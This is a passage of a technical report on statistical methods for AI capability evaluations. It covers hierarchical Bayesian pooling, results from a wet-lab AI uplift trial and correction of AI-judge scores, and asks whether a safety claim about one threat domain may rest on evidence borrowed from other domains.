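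In 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over individual items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The data came from question-and-answer benchmarks and one benchmark for AI agents, on which the researchers also tested how well the methods worked with less data. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they were not.

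The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to sample size. This stability doesn't show that they were accurate, since a prior that outweighs the data also produces similar estimates at every sample size. The evidence of lower bias comes from the question-and-answer benchmarks, where data were plentiful.

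A cluster bootstrap over anchor studies would fail in D because there are too few studies to resample. With one study, every new sample would contain that study, so the method would report no variation between studies. With two, half of the samples would contain one study twice, leaving a single point, which is not enough to fit a line. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests a variant that adds an invented individual to the data, which works much like a weak prior. Longjohn and colleagues point out that a hierarchical model can also include correlations between tasks, which the bootstrap they considered leaves out. However, the analyst has to choose priors and do more computation.

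Pooling test items can save money. *HSPR* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to estimate software agents' benchmark scores from 10% of the usual testing budget. But more precise proxy scores would hardly improve D's estimate, because nearly all its uncertainty is about what the score means for real tasks. A score of 60% on a test with 322 questions, the length of the Virology Capabilities Test, has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the log-odds of the outcome rose by 0.05 per point, this error would increase the standard error of D's estimate only from 1.20 to 1.21.

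### Pooling tasks in the wet-lab trial

The 153-person wet-lab trial pooled results within an anchor study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 77 novices had AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. They worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks without guidance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus.

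The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The risk ratio (the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

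The table shows the results for each task. The success rates follow from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
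| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

No single task showed a statistically significant difference, but four of the five ratios were above 1. The researchers therefore fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks together. The model partially pools the results across tasks and includes a term for each participant's skill, because the same people attempted every task.

For the core sequence, the hierarchical model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the ratio is above 1. For a new "typical" task and new participants, it gave a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the ratio is above 1.

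### Why the ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.32

The observed ratio of 0.79 depends only on whether each participant completed all three core tasks, and only nine did. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The hierarchical model uses every success and failure on the five tasks, including 279 successes. Partial pooling also moves the low result for molecular cloning towards the higher results for the other tasks.

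The two ratios also differ because, among people who produced the virus, a smaller share of those with AI completed the other two core tasks. Four of the 14 who produced it with AI did so, compared with five of the nine who produced it without AI. The hierarchical model predicts completion from the results on separate tasks and from general skill, so it attributes much of this difference to chance, which is reasonable with such small numbers. But if AI helped people with one task without making them better at the others, the model could overestimate AI's effect on the whole sequence.

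Pooling roughly halved the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale, but nearly all of the narrowing was at the lower end. The upper limit fell only from 2.62 to 2.35 because the estimate itself rose. Pooling therefore did little to help a developer rule out a large effect, which requires a low upper limit.

### What the four models showed

The researchers compared four models. Two used only the totals for each task, and two also included participants' skill. In each pair, one model pooled the tasks and the other treated them separately. The predictive score estimates how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit, and higher scores are better. The effective number of parameters measures how freely a model adapts to the data.

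| Model | Tasks | Predictive score | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participants' skill | pooled | −309.0 | 94.4 |
| With participants' skill | separate | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| Task totals only | pooled | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| Task totals only | separate | −364.9 | 10.0 |

Including participant skill improved the score by about 54, while pooling the tasks improved it by only about 2. The trial is therefore strong evidence that participants differed in skill but weak evidence for pooling. The separate model has ten parameters, a difficulty and an AI effect for each task, and shrinkage from pooling reduces the effective number from 10.0 to 7.2.

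All four models gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect, so that average is fairly robust to the choice among them. Their estimates for individual tasks differed more.

The pooled analysis was also post hoc. The researchers had preregistered their main tests and turned to pooling because low completion rates left those tests with little power. Reporting all four models reduces the risk that the choice of method favoured a particular answer, but the estimate of 1.32 is exploratory and another trial would have to confirm it.

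The researchers also gained information without borrowing across tasks. They recorded how far each person got through the steps of four tasks and analysed each task separately. The probability that AI helped people progress further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. An anchor study in D could also record progress through steps, which would get more information from its few participants than recording only success or failure.

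### What the figure for a new task assumes

The ratio of 1.42 applies to a new task only if that task is exchangeable with the five in the trial. The researchers chose those five to represent one laboratory workflow, from basic pipetting to a final measurement, rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt virus production, so the task results were not independent. Applying the ratio also requires similar novices, a similar laboratory and AI models from mid-2025, and it does not cover cyber security tasks.

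The interval also depends on how much the effect of AI truly varies between tasks, which is hard to estimate from five tasks. The paper describes its priors as weakly informative but doesn't give their scales. A rough calculation from the task results shows how much this variation matters. It ignores that the same people attempted all five tasks, and it uses odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when success is rare.

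| Assumed standard deviation of AI's effect between tasks (log-odds) | 95% interval for the odds ratio on a new task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 to 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 to 4.3 |

The observed effects differ slightly less than chance alone would produce on average (Q = 2.3, with four degrees of freedom). The best estimate of the spread is therefore zero, but the data are also compatible with a spread of 0.5. The paper concludes that the trial likely rules out an effect above 2.62-fold on a typical task, but that conclusion would not hold if the true spread were 0.5.

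Success rates varied far more across tasks than the effects of AI. With AI, they ranged from 10% to 82%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 in log-odds after allowing for sampling error, or 1.3 excluding the pipetting task. The earlier calculation assumed a standard deviation of only 0.6 between tasks within a domain. If it were 1.6 and each domain's evidence came from a single task, D's upper bound at τ = 0.3 would rise from −2.08 to −1.00, exactly at the threshold.

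This suggests pooling the effect of AI instead of the success rate. The claim about D concerns a success rate, so the analyst would also need to measure how often people in D succeed without AI. The analyst could reuse that baseline for several AI models, as long as other tools and sources of information did not improve much in the meantime. The analyst would still have to assume that AI has a similar relative effect across domains, which five tasks from one biology workflow cannot test.

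### One trial is still one anchor

For the proxy–outcome relation in biology, the trial's most useful result is the completion rate with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives log-odds of −2.90 with a standard error of 0.51. This estimate is more than twice as precise as the one from D's study and requires no pooling.

Plotting the trial's result against a proxy score is harder. Participants could choose among AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The trial measured the effect of this changing selection, so no single proxy score corresponds to its result. All five tasks used the same selection, so they show how outcomes vary between tasks but not how outcomes rise with the proxy score.

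The Los Alamos pilot shows why adding a second biology anchor is difficult. Its novices with ChatGPT had log-odds of 0.41, which is 3.3 higher than the trial's result. This gap is about three times its standard error. The pilot's shorter task and staff help probably explain more of the gap than differences between the AI models do. A line through these two points would mainly measure the difference in task difficulty.

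### Correcting AI judges with few labels

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people are slower and more expensive. These AI judges can be too strict or too lenient, so analysts correct their scores using a sample of answers that also have more trustworthy ratings. This problem has the same form as the proxy–outcome relation, with the judge's score as the proxy, the trusted rating as the outcome, each answer that has both as an anchor, and the grading criteria as domains.

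Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares two corrections. One is a Bayesian straight line,

trusted rating = α + β × judge's score + error

The hierarchical form of the model can use the other criteria to help estimate α and β for a new criterion with five anchors. The alternative, a neural network, can learn a curved relation.

The experiment used 1,700 answers, with 200 held back for testing. Morandi aims to recover human ratings, but the trusted ratings in this experiment came from GPT-4. The judge was a formula that distorted those ratings in known ways. The table shows the results for each of the two anchor counts tested.

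| Correction | Anchors | Average error (scale of 1 to 5) | Correlation with trusted rating | Mismatch in the distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

Morandi recommends the straight line for about 50 to 100 anchors and the neural network for about 1,000 or more. The evidence for the second recommendation is clearer. With 1,500 anchors, the neural network was better on all three measures because the formula for the judge included a curve that a straight line cannot fit. Adding anchors could not correct this, so the line's average error hardly changed.

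With 100 anchors, the straight line beat the neural network only at reproducing the distribution of scores, and that result came from a single random split of the data. When Morandi repeated the straight-line analysis 50 times with new random draws, its average mismatch was 0.060, about the same as the neural network's single result of 0.058. This experiment therefore gives little support to the advice to use a simple model when anchors are scarce, though the advice is sensible on general grounds.

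The experiment also did not test borrowing across criteria, because it used only one grading criterion. The straight line did well with 100 anchors because 100 are plenty for estimating a line.

In Morandi's data, ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.48. With 100 anchors, the estimated slope of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.04. In a domain with only two anchors, one point apart on the judge's scale, the same scatter would give a standard error of 0.68, and the data could not show how much ratings scatter around the line. The analyst would have to borrow both the slope and the scatter.

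The anchors also differ in quality. Morandi drew the anchors at random from the same collection as the test answers, which makes them exchangeable by design, and a new label takes minutes. An anchor study for a threat domain can take a year and measures its outcome with large error. Evaluators also don't draw threat domains or AI models at random from a collection that includes the next one to be evaluated, so these are not exchangeable by design.

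### Pooling relations across domains

HiBayES, the wet-lab trial and the judge experiment do not pool proxy–outcome relations across threat domains. Luettgau and colleagues mention predicting the results of human uplift studies from automated tests as a promising direction for future work, and the UK AI Security Institute's website summary of *HiBayES* likewise presents this as something the framework could do. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed separate regressions for each domain, which would share no information. The comparison with the cluster bootstrap describes hierarchical models as largely absent from AI evaluation, so even their simpler uses are uncommon.

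Existing software can already fit the three-layer model, but an analyst would still need anchor studies in several domains that each report the success rate with a specific AI model and that model's score on a suitable proxy. The wet-lab trial, the largest of its kind, does not provide this pair of figures because its participants switched between AI models.

The analyst would also have to replace priors designed for benchmarks. In its first example, HiBayES gives the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability on values below 0.2. Coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8 in log-odds, more than six times the standard deviation that such differences would have if the standard deviation between domains were 0.2. The prior did little harm there because thousands of answers outweighed it. With the four invented domains, the same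 prior would put D's upper bound at about 8%, almost the same as merging all the anchors would, and D's own study could barely correct it.

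## Testing a pooled estimate before a safety claim rests on it

Nobody has yet pooled proxy–outcome relations across threat domains, so a developer who did so for domain D would have no earlier successes to cite. A reviewer would have to test the estimate itself, mainly for whether it understates the model's capability, since that error matters most in an inability claim.

### Why the two kinds of error differ

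Pooling pulls D's estimate towards the other domains, whatever D's true rate is. The estimate therefore tends to be too low if D is more dangerous than they are, and a false safety claim can pass. If D is safer, the estimate tends to be too high, and the developer may have to delay or restrict a harmless model. Suppose that success rates averaged 40% in A, B and C, and that D's true rate was 5%. At τ = 0.3, D's pooled estimate would average 34%, and a true safety claim would practically never pass. Such false alarms are a real drawback, but SecureBio considers wrongly ruling out a catastrophic risk far worse.

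A low average error can hide a large error in the dangerous domain. Suppose that 50 domains each have a study as weak as D's, and an analyst pools each of them with A, B and C at τ = 0.3. In the 49 domains that resemble A, B and C, the expected squared error falls from 1.44 to about 0.15. The last domain lies exactly at the threshold, and its expected squared error rises from 1.44 to about 3.3. The average over all 50 still falls by 85%.

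Efron (2010), in *Rejoinder*, makes a similar point with baseball batting averages, a standard example of shrinkage. Shrinkage lowers Roberto Clemente's average from 0.400 to 0.294. Efron asks readers to imagine that the numbers are instead cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a horrible disease, and suggests the correction might then seem less desirable. He also thinks large analyses shouldn't rely on direct evidence alone, and he would like a theory of how relevant group data are to an individual estimate.

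A developer can set the rule for accepting a claim according to how much worse it is to pass a false claim than to reject a true one. If it is 19 times as bad, the expected loss is lowest when the developer accepts only claims with less than a 5% probability of being false. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Under the half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5, the probability that D exceeds the threshold is 1.3%, so the claim passes at the 5% limit and fails at the 1% limit, but a stricter limit protects people only if the estimated probability is roughly right.

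### Predicting D without its own study

To check whether the hierarchical model suits D, an analyst can leave out D's study, predict its result from A, B and C, and compare the prediction with the actual result. At τ = 0.3, the model predicts −3.00 with a standard deviation of 1.27, which includes the error in D's study. The actual result was −0.5, which is 2.0 standard deviations above the prediction. If the model were correct, a result at least this high would occur about 2.5% of the time.

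Leaving out A, B and C in turn gives gaps of −0.8, −0.3 and +0.2 standard deviations, so only D stands out.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls a notable mismatch of this kind a prior-data conflict. The agency wants companies to simulate conflicts of every plausible size before a trial starts, including the case where the drug has no effect in the target population.

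D's gap is a warning, but it doesn't refute the model. If the four comparisons were independent, at least one gap this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time. That is only a partial reason to discount D's gap, because D was the target before anyone saw the results.

A small gap would have been weak reassurance because D's study is so imprecise. If D's true height were −1, at the threshold, the study's result would be two or more standard deviations above the prediction only 33% of the time. With a standard error of 0.4, that would rise to 98%. At a true success rate of 27%, a study needs only about 32 participants to reach that standard error, if sampling is the only source of error.

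The comparison also becomes more lenient as τ increases, since the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard deviations at τ = 0.75 and 1.2 at τ = 1.5. The comparison cannot be made for a domain with no study.

### The value of τ at which the verdict changes

The analyst can also raise τ until D's upper bound reaches the threshold, which happens at about 0.72. The developer then only has to defend the claim that τ is below 0.72, which is easier to debate than a single value. At τ = 0.72, success rates of 5% in one domain and 28% in another would be barely plausible.

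The available evidence doesn't rule out such differences. METR's gap of at least 3.2 in log-odds between software and computer-use tasks is about three times the standard deviation of such gaps at τ = 0.72. That was an extreme pair, but the gap still makes it hard to justify a confident limit of 0.72 on τ.

Röver and colleagues suggest a related sensitivity analysis that repeats the calculation with priors favoring increasingly high values of τ. They consider overestimating τ less harmful than underestimating it in many cases. For D, this holds only because its own study gave a high result.

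The critical value of τ is lower if experts expect D to be more dangerous than the other domains. At τ = 0.3, the claim holds as long as the expected log-odds in D are no more than 1.2 higher than in the other domains. At τ = 0.5, the limit is 0.7, which means expecting a 10% success rate in D when the others average 5%. At τ = 0.72, the claim fails if experts expect D to have any higher log-odds than the others. A developer should therefore report the combinations of τ and expected difference at which the claim fails.

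This search still assumes a normal distribution in the top layer of the model. If D differs from the other domains for a reason of its own, such as a task without manual work, a spread that fits the others well may still be wrong for D.

### How much of the evidence is borrowed

The FDA's 2010 guidance on medical devices has a formula for converting borrowed information into participants:

effective sample size = n × V₁/V₂

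Here n is the number of participants in the new study, V₁ is the variance of the estimate without borrowing, and V₂ is the variance with borrowing. Subtracting n from nV₁/V₂ gives the number of participants borrowed, which is V₁/V₂ − 1 times the size of the new study.

For D at τ = 0.3, the multiple is 1.44/0.155 − 1, or 8.3. If D's study had ten participants, the developer would borrow the equivalent of 83 more. The table also shows the claim's probability based on A, B and C alone.

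| τ | Probability of the claim before D's study | Borrowed information, as a multiple of D's own | D's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | over 99.99% | 8.3 | 11% |
| 0.72 | 99% | 1.9 | 27% |
| 1.03 | 95% | 1.0 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 0.5 | 58% |

The FDA recommends that the prior probability of a claim be lower than the probability required for success, so that a favourable prior can't mask unfavourable results. It also warns that a prior may be too informative if it contributes more participants than the new study has. The agency judges both points case by case.

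For D, both limits happen to fall at a τ of about 1.03. One remedy in the device guidance is to set a minimum for the variance between studies and raise it until the probability before the study is low enough. For D, this would exclude any τ below about 1.03, and the claim fails at every remaining value.

In the 2026 draft, the FDA describes the same problem in trials with children. If a company gave adult results full weight, the adult evidence alone would often be enough to count as success, and it could overwhelm any results from children. The agency therefore often prefers a prior with the same centre but a larger variance.

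The multiple depends on the result when the analyst uses a method that adapts to the data. With the EXNEX model and a non-exchangeable standard deviation of 2, D's posterior variance is about 1.6, higher than the 1.44 from its study alone, so the multiple is −0.1. The FDA calls this borrowing negatively. The other domains have made D's estimate less certain, because the model leaves open whether the estimate should follow them or D's study. For adaptive methods, the FDA wants companies to recalculate the effective sample size once the trial is complete.

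The multiple reflects only precision, so it can leave out most of the effect of borrowing. At τ = 0.3, pooling lowers D's upper bound by 3.56, of which 1.33 comes from a narrower distribution and 2.23 from moving the estimate. Precision alone could not have supported the claim, because D's own estimate of −0.5 would be above the threshold even if it were perfectly precise. A reviewer should therefore also see the estimate that the prior gives by itself, which the FDA lists as another measure of influence. For D, the prior alone gives 5%, while D's own study gave 38%.

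### Simulating a dangerous outlier

A simulation can show how often the whole procedure would pass a false claim. The analyst sets D's true height at or above the threshold and the other domains' below it, then simulates anchor results. The analyst then runs the planned analysis and counts how often the claim passes. The FDA recommends the same approach for medical devices, with the true values set at the borderline where it should refuse approval.

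Such outliers are realistic. Jin and colleagues cite the MyPathway study, in which the response to a pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same HER2 gene alteration.

The table applies this to D, with the results for A, B and C fixed at their observed values. Redrawing those results as well changes the rates by less than one percentage point when τ is fixed at 0.75 or 1.5.

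| Analysis of D | Claim passes if D's true rate is 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 51% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| EXNEX, τ = 0.3, non-exchangeable standard deviation of 2 | 68% | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Half-normal prior on τ, scale 1 | 98% | 64% | 31% | 9% |
| Half-normal prior on τ, scale 0.5 | nearly 100% | 89% | 65% | 33% |

The claim is true only in the first column of results. With the narrower half-normal prior, the developer would declare D safe a third of the time even if novices succeeded in 73% of attempts. The model estimates τ from the data, but one imprecise study seldom provides enough evidence to raise the estimate before the developer decides whether D is safe.

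Simulated studies should be as small as the real ones. Schmitt and Baumann gave every basket at least ten patients so that larger baskets would not overwrite the information in smaller ones, but the ChatGPT group at Los Alamos had five people.

In its 2026 draft, the FDA advises against using this kind of error rate to measure how much an analysis borrows. The agency argues that it is inconsistent to choose a prior because the other data are relevant and then judge that prior by assuming no effect, and adds that adaptive methods borrow less when the new data conflict with the old. If a design doesn't have to control the traditional error rate, analysts can draw the true value from a range of plausible cases and calculate what share of the accepted claims is correct.

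Suppose that D has a 10% chance of being an exception with a true rate of 27%, and otherwise has a true rate of 5%. About 1% of accepted claims would be false if the developer analysed D alone, 2% with EXNEX, 7% with the half-normal prior of scale 1 and 9% with a scale of 0.5. These figures are much lower than 64% or 89%, but they depend on the invented 10%, and four domains can't show how common dangerous exceptions are.

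The FDA's second argument is also weaker for D than for most drug trials, because a method can respond to a conflict only if the new data are precise enough to reveal it. A developer should therefore report both kinds of error rate. The FDA still wants the simulations to include pessimistic cases.

### What a report should disclose

The FDA draft sets out in detail what companies should submit. Adapted to threat domains, a report on D should contain

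- the estimate and upper bound for D without pooling, with the planned pooling, and with more and less borrowing;
- the prior for every standard deviation, the evidence for it and the date on which the developer fixed it;
- every anchor study that the developer considered, including unfavourable ones, with a reason for each exclusion;
- the reasons for grouping the domains and any reason to expect D to differ;
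- the borrowed information, the probability of the claim before D's study, and the size of any conflict between D's result and the prediction;
- the simulations, with their code and the cases they cover.

The FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results of the trials that will supply the borrowed data. For threat domains, it is often too late to do this because many anchor studies are already public. But a developer could still register the prior and the grouping of domains before running a new study in D.

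The draft also contains a useful test of exchangeability. If the domains are exchangeable, seeing the values without their labels should not help anyone guess the labels. A reviewer could show four success rates, 4%, 5%, 6% and 38%, to specialists who haven't seen the studies and ask them to match each rate to a domain. If most of them assign 38% to D, they had a reason to expect D to be different, and the developer should have included that reason in the model.

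Evidence for the prior on τ is the hardest item to provide for AI, because with so few anchors, a prior for threat domains would have to rely largely on expert opinion. The FDA's device guidance warns that priors based on expert opinion can delay or jeopardise approval if the agency's advisers disagree with the opinions. The FDA draft is more open to formal surveys of experts, but advises companies to consult the agency first.

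European regulators have similar concerns. The European Medicines Agency reports that participants in its workshop on Bayesian statistics discussed error rates, transparent priors, sensitivity analyses and the limits of borrowing in small populations. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, fears that parts of the American draft covering priors, documentation and sensitivity analyses could be too burdensome, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

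An AI developer could present a pooled estimate as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposals from SecureBio and from Vaccaro and colleagues set sensible requirements for the evidence within each domain, but they don't limit how much a conclusion about one domain may rest on evidence from others. Gupta and colleagues want each domain assessed independently, which would in effect set that limit at zero.

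A drug company has to justify its prior to an agency that can refuse approval, while an AI developer that evaluates its own model may both choose the prior and accept the claim. The developer's disclosures are of little use unless someone outside the company can check them and object.

### Whether borrowing alone may carry a claim

Regulators have accepted claims that depended on borrowing. The FDA approved intravenous belimumab for children with lupus, an autoimmune disease, after a randomised trial with 93 children. Lupus is rare in children, so the trial was too small to support formal conclusions by itself. The agency judged the disease similar enough in adults and children to rely on adult trials, and it added a Bayesian analysis that borrowed from them. Its 95% interval excluded "no effect" once the prior weight on the adult results was at least 55%. The claim about D needs a weight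 of at least 98% under the mixture described earlier, although the two weights aren't strictly comparable because they also depend on the alternative prior.

The best argument for allowing such claims is that the other domains contain relevant evidence. Without it, a developer using only D's small study would fail to establish the claim about half the time, even if D's true success rate were 5%. Larger studies of every domain for every new model aren't feasible, and refusing to borrow from other domains amounts to assuming an extreme value of τ.

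Opponents can reply that a study tests the claim only if some realistic result would make the claim fail. At τ = 0.3, practically no result in D would. The study then adds credibility to the report without having tested the claim, and pooling hides a dangerous exception, which is the one case the study was meant to detect.

They can also point out that borrowing is better justified in medicine. FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a teaching case on belimumab, describes borrowing adult data for children as an option when there is enough evidence that the course and mechanism of the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. Nobody has comparable evidence that test scores translate into practical success the same way in biology as in cyber attacks.

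The second argument is stronger for D's actual result, because the claim can pass only if borrowing overturns that result. It would be weaker if D's study had found a success rate of 8% with the same standard error. The upper bound from D alone would then be 37%, so the claim would still fail. But at τ = 1.03, where the borrowed information only equals D's own, the bound would be 21% and the claim would pass. Borrowing would then support a result that already favored the claim, and the claim would still have failed if D's study had found a rate above about 14%.

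Even this limited borrowing increases the risk of a false claim. If D's true success rate were 27%, the claim would be false but would still pass 25% of the time, compared with 5% using D's data alone. If the true rate were 5%, the claim would be true, and borrowing would raise its chance of passing from 51% to 84%. Some reviewers might accept this trade-off for a model that the developer can still restrict after release, but a one-in-four chance of missing a dangerous domain would be much harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download.
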